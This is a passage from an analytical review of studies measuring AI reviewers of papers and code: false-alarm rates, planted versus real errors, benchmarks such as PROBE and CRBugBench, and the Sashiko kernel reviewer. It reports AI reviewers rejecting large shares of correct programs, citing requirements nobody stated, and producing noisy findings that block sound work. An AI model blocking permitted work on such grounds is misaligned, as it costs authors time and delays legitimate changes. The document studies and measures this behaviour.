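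The neutral edits also had a large effect on the reviews. Depending on the reviewer, between 27% and 57% of all the distinct points made before or after such an edit appeared in both reviews. These figures are approximate because the model that matched the points was right about 78% of the time. A blocking finding that disappears when the author switches to British spelling is hard to defend, whether or not it is true. The neutral edits also included small spelling and grammar mistakes, which Zubeldia and colleagues would have counted as errors to catch.

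Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, used repaired code as the control. They collected 7,553 problems that people had reported on GitHub while trying to reproduce 1,149 machine-learning papers. An agent received the paper and its code, usually the version from just before someone reported the problem, and had to predict what would go wrong without running anything. For 150 of the problems, the researchers could also recover the code from just after the fix, and they counted a false positive if the agent still reported the fixed problem in that version.

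The rates ranged from 1.4% to 3.5%, the lowest that any of these studies reports for a full set of reviewers. But they count only repeats of the one problem that had been fixed. An agent could make nine other false claims about the same code and still score 0%. Li and colleagues call the measure conservative because a single matching finding counts against the whole paper. That is true for the fixed problem, but the measure is little guide to how often a finding is wrong. The best and worst agents also differ by only about three papers.

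*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Sakana AI, planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers and used a model to score whether reviews found them. In 99.9% of tests on unmodified papers, the scorer correctly answered that the review had not found a planted contradiction. This figure is not a false-alarm rate for the reviewers, because it does not count their own false claims about those papers. The scorer also recognised only 86.8% of the cases where the team's own reviewer had found the contradiction, so that reviewer's detection scores are probably somewhat too low.

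### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The usual objection to these tests, that real authors make different mistakes, applies mainly to recall. The false-alarm figures come from clean copies, which contain only what the authors wrote themselves, so they don't depend on how realistic the planted errors are.

The objection has some support for recall. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their planted contradictions, and the readers thought that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A reviewer might notice the poor fit without understanding the error. But their method of ranking contradictions seems sound. They mapped how each statement in a paper supports its main claims, and reviewers caught fewer contradictions the further the altered statement was from a main claim. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if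 awkward wording were the only clue.

A planted error also tends to contradict text that the researchers left unchanged, such as when the abstract reports 140 galaxies and the table reports 14. An author's own mistake may run consistently through the whole paper. Authors also often omit information. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak were all deletions of information. Most of the other tests plant errors by changing or adding text, so they include few omissions.

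Dycke and Gurevych accept that their planted errors probably differ from real ones, but argue that a reviewer that misses planted errors will miss real ones too. That follows only if the planted errors are at least as easy to notice as real ones. Some of theirs were slight, such as adding the word "significant" to a claim, and a reviewer that misses such an edit may still notice a more serious mistake. Their annotators judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but agreed with each other only weakly on this.

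Tests on real errors have a different problem, which is that nobody has a complete list of them. Xi and colleagues describe SPOT, a set of 91 errors that Son and colleagues (2025) had people annotate in 83 papers, drawing on withdrawn preprints and on PubPeer, a website where readers post criticisms of published papers. Withdrawal notices often don't say exactly what was wrong, withdrawn preprints may have errors besides the stated one, and a critic on PubPeer can be mistaken. Recall on real errors also depends heavily on what the scorer accepts as a match. *ReproRepo* uses real problems too, and its best agent matched 25% of them exactly in the newest set of papers, but 58% under a looser standard that accepts a related problem in the same part of the code.

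### Whether clean copies are clean

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for mistakes in 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. One GPT-5 model listed objective mistakes and a second removed those it classified as false. This checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers checked all 316 findings in 60 of the papers by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They chose the 60 from papers where the checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake, so its precision may differ in the rest. Even so, most published papers in the field probably contain a few real mistakes.

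Clean copies can contain real mistakes, so a study that counted every finding on them as false would make its reviewers look much worse than they are. Zubeldia and colleagues avoid this by judging each finding. Their clean copies were preprints, some of which no referee had yet read, and the great majority of findings on them were not judged false. In *FLAWS*, real mistakes can lower the detection score because they can take the planted error's place in a model's limited list of findings. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to limit this, but the papers in which Bianchi's team found mistakes had also passed peer review.

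Most of the real mistakes were minor. Of the checker's 316 findings, the researchers judged 53 wrong, 177 correct but minor, and 86 correct and substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result or mislead a typical reader. If only substantive mistakes should block a paper, the checker's precision falls from 83% to 27%. The checker could partly separate substantive mistakes from minor ones. It labelled 76 of the 263 confirmed findings substantive, and the researchers agreed on 62 of those.

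One of the substantive findings concerned a theorem that a certain method of encoding graphs (networks of points and links) never gives two different graphs the same code. The checker pointed to an unjustified step in the proof, which left open whether the theorem was true. A researcher then disproved it by constructing two different graphs with identical codes. Anyone can check such a counterexample by hand, which makes it much like a failing case. The finding also shows that the checker can find a mistake that contradicts nothing else in the paper.

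Many of the 53 false findings came from misreading the page. In one paper, the software that converted the PDF to text dropped a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. In another, the checker misread the indentation in an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". A third paper used the letter Z for a quantity that usually has a different symbol. An author could rebut any of these quickly, and Bianchi and colleagues say that conversion errors are fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation.

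Their 17% of false findings falls within the 11.5% to 22.7% that Zubeldia and colleagues report for single models with the long prompt on machine-learning papers. The two studies' results differ for mathematics. Across its 2,500 papers, the checker classified 54% of its findings as mathematics and formulas. If the share was the same in the 60 papers that people examined, about 170 of the 316 findings were mathematical. Even if all 53 false findings were mathematical, only 31% of the mathematical findings would be false, compared with 67% in Zubeldia and colleagues' study.

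The second model in Bianchi's checker may have removed many false mathematical findings before anyone counted them. The researchers who did the grading had also built the checker, and may have graded it leniently. Or Skepthical's mathematics module may have rejected correct findings. Mathematicians with no stake in either system could help settle which explanation is right by grading a sample of the findings the module rejected.

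## Code reviewers tested on correct code and on known bugs

Published papers often contain real mistakes, so researchers can seldom be sure that a supposedly clean copy has no errors. They can be surer about short programs, because a test suite can show whether a program does what its description requires. They can then give a reviewer correct and broken programs and count how often it rejects the correct ones and passes the broken ones. A rejection in such a test is the closest laboratory equivalent of a reviewer blocking work in practice.

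### Rejecting code that meets its requirement

Jin and Chen tested five models on more than 700 small Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task has a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Each model judged every program without running it, under three prompts. The first prompt asked only whether the code meets the requirement, yes or no. The second asked for the same answer followed by a short explanation. The third asked for the answer and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

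The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, in that order. This is a false-positive rate in the terms used here, although Jin and Chen call it a false-negative rate.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 35.9 / 35.0 | 58.5 / 74.1 / 45.0 | 73.2 / 87.9 / 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 34.7 / 25.0 | 23.2 / 35.1 / 22.5 | 34.1 / 39.6 / 32.5 |
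| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 58.5 / 40.0 | 34.1 / 55.7 / 40.0 | 36.0 / 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 74.7 / 52.5 | 86.6 / 91.9 / 87.5 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 60.9 / 40.0 | 31.1 / 47.8 / 32.5 | 48.8 / 74.3 / 62.5 |

Even under the simplest prompt, the models rejected between a quarter and three-quarters of the correct programs. Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts make this worse. Compared with the simplest prompt, asking for a fix did raise the rejection rate in all 15 combinations of model and collection, but asking only for an explanation didn't consistently do so. It raised the rate in eight combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one. GPT-4o and Llama got much worse when asked only for an explanation, while Mistral improved on all three collections.

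The order of the questions may explain part of this. Under every prompt the model gives its verdict first, so it can't use the explanation to reach the verdict. The third prompt also has instructions only for what to do after a "no", which may suggest that "no" is expected. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which a model did better when it analysed the code before giving its verdict than it did with simple prompts, but they did not test that order themselves.

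The stricter prompts caught more bugs but also rejected more correct programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs under the simplest prompt and almost none under the longest, while the correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. It made about 14 extra false rejections for each extra bug caught, in a test where half the programs are buggy. If 5% of programs were buggy, GPT-4o's rates on HumanEval would give about five false rejections for each bug caught with the simplest prompt and 14 with the longest.

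The false rejections included 4,190 with a stated reason. Of these, 48% were for supposed logic errors, often without an input that would show the error. Another 14% relied on an added requirement, 13% were for supposed boundary errors (such as "less than" where "less than or equal" was needed) and 12% relied on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about speed or style were rare. Most of these rejections therefore rested on a claim about behaviour that someone could in principle check by running the program.

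GPT-4o rejected a few programs while describing them as correct, which accounted for nearly all of the 61 cases where its explanation contradicted its verdict. In most of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it accepted the program and then described a defect. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o also classified the answers as contradictory or consistent.

A reviewer that correctly rejects a defective program may still misidentify the defect, which the calculations of false blocks per catch did not account for. Jin and Chen compared the explanations for correctly rejected programs with the known bug. Depending on the model and collection, the explanation matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, though it matched the symptom in over 90%. The symptom is usually "incorrect output", which is easy to get right. The types are also broad, and a mismatch can be harmless. In one example,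 a loop that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified that condition, but this counted as a mismatch because the model classified the problem as missing logic and the label was a wrong value. The share of rejections that would have misdirected an author is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest, but Jin and Chen did not measure it.

### Running the reviewer's own fix

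Jin and Chen then tried to filter out false rejections by executing code. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, their filter runs both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The filter overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the collection's tests and has the model judge again, up to twice. If the case is still unresolved, the rejection stands.

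With the filter, the share of correct programs rejected, averaged over the five models, fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is a very good trade, but the filter had an unusual advantage because the collection's tests define what counts as correct, and a team with tests that good would rarely need a reviewer to check whether a function works.

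A correct program passes the collection's tests, so the rejections that remain after execution presumably come from GPT-4o's extra tests, some of which must expect the wrong answer or cover inputs that the requirement leaves open. If so, the oracle problem accounts for most of the remaining error.

The unfiltered rates in this second experiment differ from those in the table by up to 12.5 points for the same model, prompt and collection, so small gaps in the table may mean little. Jin and Chen also accept that a requirement can have several sensible readings, and that a reviewer would be marked wrong for choosing a different one from the reference program. The programs are tiny compared with a typical repository and several of the models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current product would perform. However, a few words of prompt can change the rates, which is a reason to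 retest a reviewer whenever someone edits its instructions.

### A comparison with human reviewers

Jin and Chen did not have people judge the same programs. An appendix to *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with people, but the reviewers there judged programming tasks, not code changes. The project turns GitHub pull requests into tasks for testing models, and the reviewers decided whether each task was fit to use, meaning that its problem description was clear and its tests matched the description.

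The appendix does not define its positive class, but it describes GPT-5's low recall as missing many problematic tasks, which implies that "positive" means "problematic". The table follows this reading, so the false-positive rate is the share of sound tasks that a reviewer flagged. If "positive" meant "sound" instead, GPT-5 would have rejected 63% of the sound tasks and would be the harshest reviewer instead of the most lenient.

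| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4% | 42.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.1% | 61.5% | 92.6% |
| Senior human annotator | 99.1% | 30.8% | 96.4% |
| Lead human annotator | 96.3% | 30.8% | 96.3% |

Both people found nearly all the problematic tasks, while GPT-5 found just over a third. Each person also wrongly flagged about twice the share of sound tasks that GPT-5 did. The other two models found nearly as many of the problematic tasks as the people did, but wrongly flagged more of the sound ones.

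These rates come from very few sound tasks. All five rows are consistent with a sample of 216 problematic tasks and only 26 sound ones, which would mean that GPT-5 wrongly flagged 4 sound tasks, each human annotator 8, Gemini 11 and Claude 16. The same imbalance explains why Wang and colleagues describe the models' precision as close to that of senior annotators. With 216 of 242 tasks problematic, a reviewer that flagged every task would have a precision of 89%. If only 5% of tasks were problematic, Claude's precision would be about 7% and the senior annotator's about 15%.

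### Human comments as the reference set

When a reviewer gives a simple verdict on each item, the verdict is either right or wrong. Pull request reviewers usually write open-ended comments instead, and someone has to decide which comments describe real problems. The choice of reference set then strongly affects how noisy a reviewer appears.

Many benchmarks grade a model's review against the comments that human reviewers wrote on the same change. SWR-Bench, by Zeng and colleagues, gives the model a full pull request, asks for comments on whatever needs changing, and compares them with what people had asked for. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that human comments are a poor standard. Reviewers nitpick, and authors sometimes accept a pointless request to keep the peace, so a model can lose recall by leaving out a comment that nobody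 needed. It can also lose precision by finding a bug that the reviewers missed. Low precision on such a benchmark can therefore come from false claims or from correct ones that the reviewers didn't make, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

The benchmark c-CRAB scores automated reviews with executable tests derived from human comments, rather than by comparing the texts. A separate coding agent tries to repair the change using only the automated review, and the review succeeds if the repaired code passes the tests. This avoids arguments about whether two differently worded comments mean the same thing, and it measures whether a comment is useful to whoever has to act on it. But the score also depends on the coding agent, which might repair the code despite a vague review or fail despite a good one. And because the tests come from human comments, a reviewer gets no credit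 for finding a real bug that the humans missed.

Another project, AACR-Bench, supplements the human comments with model-written ones that people have checked, so fewer valid findings count as false. The reference set still omits any bug that neither the people nor those models noticed.

### One verified bug in each change

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people confirmed by fixing them. Half come from review comments that led the author to change the code before the merge. The other half come from later bug reports, which the researchers traced through the history of the repaired lines to the pull request that introduced each bug. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 public repositories and 800 from two private repositories at one large company. When the researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand, 37 were concrete defects that a reviewer could have detected.

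The agent receives the repository as it stood at the time and isn't told that the change has a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three models vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. Claude Opus 5 listed the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of the public tasks, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Opus 5's rate was 80% for bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64% for bugs that people found afterwards. All four models tested on the private repositories did worse there, by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff.

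This is a strong result for recall, but the benchmark hardly measures noise. Every change in it has a bug, so false blocks on sound changes can't be counted. Nobody judged the findings that did not match the known bug, either. On the changes whose bugs people caught before the merge, Opus 5 made 5.8 findings per review and had the known bug in its top ten 86% of the time. Its precision on those changes could be anywhere from about 15%, if every other finding was false, to 100%, if every other finding was a real bug.

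The researchers recommend a prompt that asks for more comprehensive findings, because it improves recall with little extra computing. For Claude Opus 4.8, on bugs caught before the merge, the prompt raised the share found in the top ten findings from 71.5% to 78.4%, and the average number of findings per change from 2.7 to 4.4. Over 100 changes, that is about 170 more findings for seven more known bugs. For Opus 5, it was 350 more findings for about one more known bug. The benchmark doesn't penalize the extra findings, but they would make more work for an author who had to answer each one before merging.

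A team could limit the noise by letting only the top-ranked findings block a merge. Of the known bugs the agents found, 89% were among their first three findings. Opus 5 ranked the known bug first in 48% of the changes whose bugs were caught before the merge and in 36% of the others. This rule would still block correct changes, because any list with at least one finding has a top-ranked one.

Possible sources of false findings also appear in the agents' logs. The six strongest models opened the file with the known bug in 96% of reviews and reported something about that file in 80%, but identified the bug in only 56%. So in about a quarter of reviews, the agent complained about the right file but missed the bug that people later fixed, though some of those complaints may have been about other real bugs. Across all the models, only 8% of the agents' steps ran any code. In one task from Selenium,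 a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

### Bugs that maintainers fixed

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured both precision and recall, then examined the findings that didn't match the reference set. Its agents audited whole repositories instead of single changes, so the rates don't apply directly to pull request reviewers. The study is still the clearest demonstration of how much the reference set matters.

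The researchers took 20 public repositories in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025. They used language models to find bug fixes among the 13,254 commits (saved sets of edits) from the following 18 months, and to check which of the bugs were already present at the start. This produced a reference set of 2,457 bugs. A researcher-led check of 100 of them rejected 12, and an agent that checked all of them rejected 8.5%, but the two checks agreed so little about which bugs to reject that the team kept the whole set.

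When asked to audit each repository in a single session, GPT-5.6 Luna reported only 65 findings across all 20 repositories. Of these, 32% matched the reference set, but Luna found under 1% of the reference bugs. The team therefore split the repositories into 740 groups of files and ran a separate session on each, which raised Luna's recall to 7.6% but lowered its precision to 7%. An agent that reports only the first few problems it notices may well be a better model for a blocking reviewer than one that has to search every file.

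The table shows the results of the longer audits. The last column comes from a panel of models that judged 100 findings from each agent, whether or not they matched the reference set.

| Agent | Findings | Recall | Precision | Judged real by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6,675 | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 94% |
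| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,093 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 89% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 6,029 | 15.8% | 7.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,867 | 9.8% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% |

In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol with more reasoning effort had the highest recall, 20.8%, and no agent had a precision above 8.1%. Recall rose almost in step with the number of findings, while precision barely changed, so the stronger agents found more of the reference bugs mainly by reporting more findings overall. Claude Opus 5 audited only five of the repositories, where it had a recall of 21% and a precision of 10%, much like GPT-5.6 Sol on the same five. Its far better score on CRBugBench is consistent with this result, because there it had only one change to examine and knew that any new bug must be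 connected with that change.

Scored against the reference set, 93% of GPT-5.6 Sol's findings were false, but the panel rejected only 5% of them. A team choosing between Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 by the reference set alone would consider them equally noisy, because their precision differs by less than one percentage point. The panel, however, rejected 36% of Sonnet's findings.

Precision also varies with how many bugs the maintainers fixed. Averaged over the agents, it was 23% on pypdf, a PDF library whose maintainers fixed 165 of the reference bugs, and 0.6% on jose, a cryptography library whose maintainers fixed three. When a project fixes very few bugs, an agent's report of a real bug will nearly always count as wrong.

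Requiring agreement between runs raised precision only slightly, from 7% for an average run of GPT-5.6 Luna to 10.5% for findings that all ten runs reported. The runs agreed with each other far more than with the maintainers, even within a single type of bug, so a repeated finding mostly reflects what this kind of agent tends to notice.

### How far to trust the panel

The panel's first two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, tried to demonstrate each bug by running code before judging the finding. If they disagreed, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra judged it. If those two also disagreed, the finding counted as inconclusive. The panel confirmed 96% of the findings that matched the reference set and 84% of those that did not. All four judges were also among the agents being tested, though Gemini's findings ranked near the bottom.

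One of the researchers graded 180 of the findings without knowing the panel's verdicts or which agent had made each finding. Paina and colleagues report 93% agreement between the researcher and the panel, but this excludes every finding on which either was undecided. Agreement appears lower when those findings are included.

| Researcher's verdict | Panel confirmed | Panel rejected | Panel inconclusive | Total |
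|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 103 | 0 | 0 | 103 |
| Not a bug | 9 | 19 | 6 | 34 |
| Unsure | 35 | 5 | 3 | 43 |

The panel confirmed every finding that the researcher confirmed, along with 9 of the 34 that the researcher rejected and 35 of the 43 that the researcher couldn't decide. In every clear disagreement, the panel confirmed a finding that the researcher had rejected, so it probably confirms too many. In this sample it confirmed 86% of the findings on which it reached a verdict. By the researcher's verdicts, the share of real bugs was 57% if none of the undecided findings were real, and 81% if all of them were. Even 57% is about eight times the precision against the reference set, so the main result holds. But the researcher, who had helped build the benchmark and had no deadline, couldn't decide almost a quarter of the findings, and an author facing a block would presumably struggle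 with many of them too.

### A ceiling for a perfect bug finder

Even a perfect bug finder would have low precision on this benchmark. If it reported exactly the bugs that maintainers will fix over the next ten years, those fixed after the first 18 months would count as false positives, because the reference set includes only bugs fixed by then.

To estimate how many others there are, Paina and colleagues looked at how quickly the fixes tailed off. They measured time in bug-fixing commits, because some projects make many more of these per month than others. Let F(x) be the share of all eventual fixes that have happened by the time of the x-th bug-fixing commit. If a project fixed k of the original bugs during N such commits, the number it will have fixed by some later point H is:

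k × F(H) / F(N)

If the pace doesn't change, H is about 6.7 times N, because ten years contains about 6.7 periods of 18 months. The team had to estimate the shape of F from the data, so they fitted three standard curves. The simplest, an exponential, gives every remaining bug the same chance of being fixed at each commit. A lognormal curve has a much longer tail of late fixes.

The curves give between 5,195 and 5,884 bugs fixed within five years, and between 7,197 and 9,389 within ten. The 2,457 reference bugs are 47% of the smallest total and 26% of the largest, so a perfect finder could reach an estimated precision of at most 26% to 47%. The best agents reached about 8%, so most of their shortfall has some other cause.

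The extrapolation has some support, since curves fitted to the first half of each project's fixes predicted 928, 957 and 1,008 fixes in the second half, when the true number was 1,049. However, the estimate looks ten years ahead, much further than the nine months in this test. Over unlimited time, the exponential curve gives about 13,000 bugs and the lognormal nearly 750,000, although they fit the observed period about equally well. The estimate also applies one curve to every project. Under the exponential version, two-thirds of the eventual fixes have already been made in sqlglot, a busy library for database queries, compared with 5% in pygments, a much quieter one for colouring code. The ceiling for a single project could therefore be far outside the range of 26% to 47%.

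The study estimates from the same totals that most of the real bugs the agents found would stay unfixed for ten years. The agents showed no clear preference for bugs that maintainers fixed early or late in the 18 months. If this also holds for later fixes, an agent with a precision of 7% against the reference set would have a precision of 21% to 27% against all the bugs that maintainers fix within ten years. The panel judged 85% of findings real, so at least 58% of findings would be real bugs that stay unfixed for ten years, which is more than two-thirds of the real ones. With the researcher's range of 57% to 81% instead of 85%, the share of real bugs left unfixed would be between 53% and 74%.

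### Whether a true bug that nobody would fix should block

Findings of this kind are true and can often be demonstrated, so requiring evidence won't filter them out. The earlier calculation doesn't quite apply either, because it covers only defects that the author has to repair anyway. If nobody would ever have repaired the defect, correctly blocking the change adds all the work of the repair. Suppose the repair takes two hours and the bug would have taken up less than two hours of users' and developers' time over its lifetime. Blocking the change then takes more time than it saves, even if the bug is certain.

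Paina and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers can't fix bugs they don't know about and may lack the time to fix others. But they argue that if time were the only limit, the unfixed bugs would be of the same types as the fixed ones, and they aren't. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. A missing branch for some supported kind of input makes up 8% of findings and 18% of fixes. They infer from this that the reference set reflects what maintainers care about.

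The inference is weaker than it looks, because the pattern would be the same if maintainers didn't know about the bugs. People mostly discover bugs by using software. They notice at once when a missing branch stops a file from loading, but a slightly wrong number can go unnoticed for years and still do harm. The maintainers' fixes also more often involved a particular platform, or output that a person has to look at, as one would expect if bugs reach maintainers through use. PROBE shows that maintainers did not fix most of what the agents found, but it doesn't show that they would have declined to fix it had they known about it.

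New code also differs from the code that PROBE examined. Most bugs in an old repository have been there through years of use, and fixing them can break programs that rely on the faulty behaviour. Repairs are easier in a pull request because its author still has the code in mind and nobody depends on it yet. Half the bugs in CRBugBench are there because an author agreed to fix something before merging. A bug that was in the repository before the change is a much weaker reason to block it, since blocking the change doesn't remove the bug.

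A true finding about new code should block the change when the harm is likely to outweigh the work of fixing the bug. A failing case shows only that the bug exists, so the reviewer also needs to identify who would run into it and what would happen to them. A wrong total on a customer's invoice easily justifies blocking. A crash when someone requests a chart with a negative width probably doesn't, and an advisory comment is enough, since the author can still fix it if they think it's worth ten minutes.

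## Automated reviewers observed in daily use

The tests described so far all scored reviewers against a known reference, such as a list of bugs or a set of correct programs. A team that uses a reviewer every day has no such reference, so it can't calculate recall or a false-positive rate. It can only observe how people respond to the findings, and those responses are often wrong.

### What people's reactions can measure

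| Measure | Why the reviewer may look too good | Why it may look too bad |
|---|---|---|
| Comments followed by a code change | Authors comply with wrong comments to get the change merged | Authors ignore correct comments because they are busy |
| Threads marked as resolved | Authors close threads without doing anything | Authors fix the bug and forget to close the thread |
| Findings marked as wrong | Most people don't bother to mark a wrong finding | Authors mark a true finding as wrong because they misread it |
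| Bugs that people fix later | Bugs that nobody has noticed yet don't count as missed | A real bug that nobody ever fixes counts as a false alarm |
| Time from opening a change to merging it | Authors who ignore every comment merge quickly | Fixing a real bug takes time |

The share of comments that lead to code changes is a less reliable measure of a reviewer's accuracy when the reviewer can block a merge. It looks the most convincing of the measures because changing code takes effort and suggests that the author agreed. But if a reviewer with blocking power wrongly demands a check for an empty list, adding the check takes a minute and arguing may take an hour. The share could therefore rise after a team gives the reviewer that power, even though the reviewer is no more accurate.

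A longer time to merge does not by itself show that an automated reviewer made errors, since fixing the extra bugs it finds also takes time. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier industrial study of a commercial reviewer that helped developers detect more bugs. Pull requests took longer to close in that study because some of the reviewer's suggestions were redundant or inaccurate.

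Asking developers directly avoids some of these problems. Nine Ericsson developers spent fifteen days using an in-house reviewer built on small open models that are now very old. Four said it saved them time. When asked what unsatisfactory reviews lacked, two said the reviews were factually wrong, three said they focused on irrelevant areas, and four said they sometimes just explained the code. Most complaints were therefore about usefulness, which a count of false claims would not measure. Meta asked engineers about individual suspected bugs, which gives better evidence but takes more of their time.

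### Figures from companies

Anthropic reportedly says engineers mark under 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure depends on how many findings engineers mark at all. Suppose a reviewer makes 1,000 findings, and engineers mark 42 as correct and 8 as incorrect. Then 0.8% of all findings are marked incorrect, but 16% of the marked ones are, and nobody knows whether the other 950 are correct. The figure also leaves out missed bugs and true findings that were too minor to mention.

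Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools*, tested five AI code reviewers on 60 old pull requests that had each introduced a bug. Analysts at the research firm Signal65 graded the findings by hand.

| Reviewer | Real bugs | Critical ones among them | Incorrect findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 71 | 18 | 3 | 96% |
| CodeRabbit | 93 | 25 | 4 | 96% |
| Greptile | 38 | 9 | 6 | 86% |
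| Qodo Merge | 129 | 22 | 30 | 81% |
| GitHub Copilot | 74 | 8 | 41 | 64% |

Lewis declares CodeRabbit the clear leader. According to the cover, the study was made "in partnership with" another organisation. Signal65 discloses that it does consulting and other work for companies named in the paper, but does not disclose who paid for this study. It is safest to treat the ranking as coming from an interested party.

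One grading rule also favoured CodeRabbit. The "incorrect" column counts trivial suggestions as well as false claims, but only those posted as comments on specific lines. CodeRabbit puts its most minor remarks in a separate menu, so the analysts didn't grade them. A rival that posted the same remarks beside the code could have lost precision. Hiding trivial remarks helps users but doesn't make a reviewer's claims more accurate. Precision would probably be lower for all five reviewers on ordinary changes, because most of those are sound, whereas every pull request in the test had a bug.

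### Sashiko in the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, work more publicly than most companies. They send proposed changes, called patches, to open mailing lists and argue there about the reviews. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a reviewer that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to read every patch on the main list and several other lists. Gushchin works for Google, which pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project.

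Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs that developers had later fixed. It found 53%, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Some of the rest, such as tricky build failures, are nearly impossible to spot by reading code. The project's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, gives 53.6% and describes this as in some sense better than human reviewers, who had missed all 1,000.

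Comparing Sashiko with human reviewers on these 1,000 bugs is unfair to the humans, because any bug they caught before the merge never entered the kernel and so isn't in the sample. If someone had collected 1,000 bugs that Sashiko missed and people caught, Sashiko would have scored 0%. The result does show that Sashiko can find many bugs that get past the existing process, which is a good reason to run it alongside human reviewers.

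The test did not measure false positives. Gushchin calls them "much harder" to measure, and judged from reading some reviews that Sashiko is rarely completely wrong but sometimes nitpicks. The documentation puts the false-positive rate "well within 20% range" based on limited manual checks, with most of that in a grey zone. It doesn't define the rate or give the number of reviews checked, and the shorter *About Sashiko* page includes the 53.6% figure but no false-positive rate. Gushchin asked for a vetted set of perfect commits to test against. Stoakes (2026), in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, replied that the kernel may have no such commits. Stoakes, a maintainer of the kernel's memory-management code, was also finding more noise from Sashiko than from a related set of prompts run through Claude, along with some real bugs.

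Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management patches to apply, tried counting authors' replies to emails in which he had mentioned Sashiko. Stoakes quotes the count in a later message. In 22 cases the author replied that the patch needed changes, in two that it didn't, and in one the reply was unclear. A few more authors said that their patch was fine but other code needed changing, and about 10 to 15 had not answered. Authors agreed to change their patch in 88% of the 25 cases in the first three groups, but in only 50% to 60% of all cases.

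Even the lower figure could be too generous. Some patch authors may have made changes they thought unnecessary, because they were answering the person who would decide whether to take their patch. The count also treats a whole review as one item. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, reports that Stoakes also raised this objection. It extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews led to a change, and only one finding in each of those was right, then 26% of the findings were right. The true share could also be much higher, because some of the unanswered reviews may have been correct.

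The same analysis sorted the findings by topic, using patterns in their wording, and did not check whether they were true. About 9% concerned bugs that existed before the patch. These findings appeared in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. Patch authors who received those reviews had to read about somebody else's bug and perhaps felt obliged to answer. The analysis also looked for findings that Sashiko repeated across patches, which would have explained some of the annoyance, but found almost none.

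Within a week of the announcement, developers were discussing a rule against applying patches until their authors had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions. Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of the process. Someone in the thread, apparently Morton, argued that the first rule is not to add bugs, and that Sashiko finds them even if its hit rate is only 50%. Stoakes, quoted in a reply by Falcato (2026), suggested waiting until the hit rate was above 90%. Another participant wrote that Sashiko was hallucinating and raising irrelevant points, and that its comments took a lot of time to decode.

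Both positions can be right about the same reviewer. A 50% hit rate is excellent for an optional tool that finds bugs everyone else missed. But if every question must be answered, authors and maintainers also have to deal with the other 50%, and they can't control how many questions there are.

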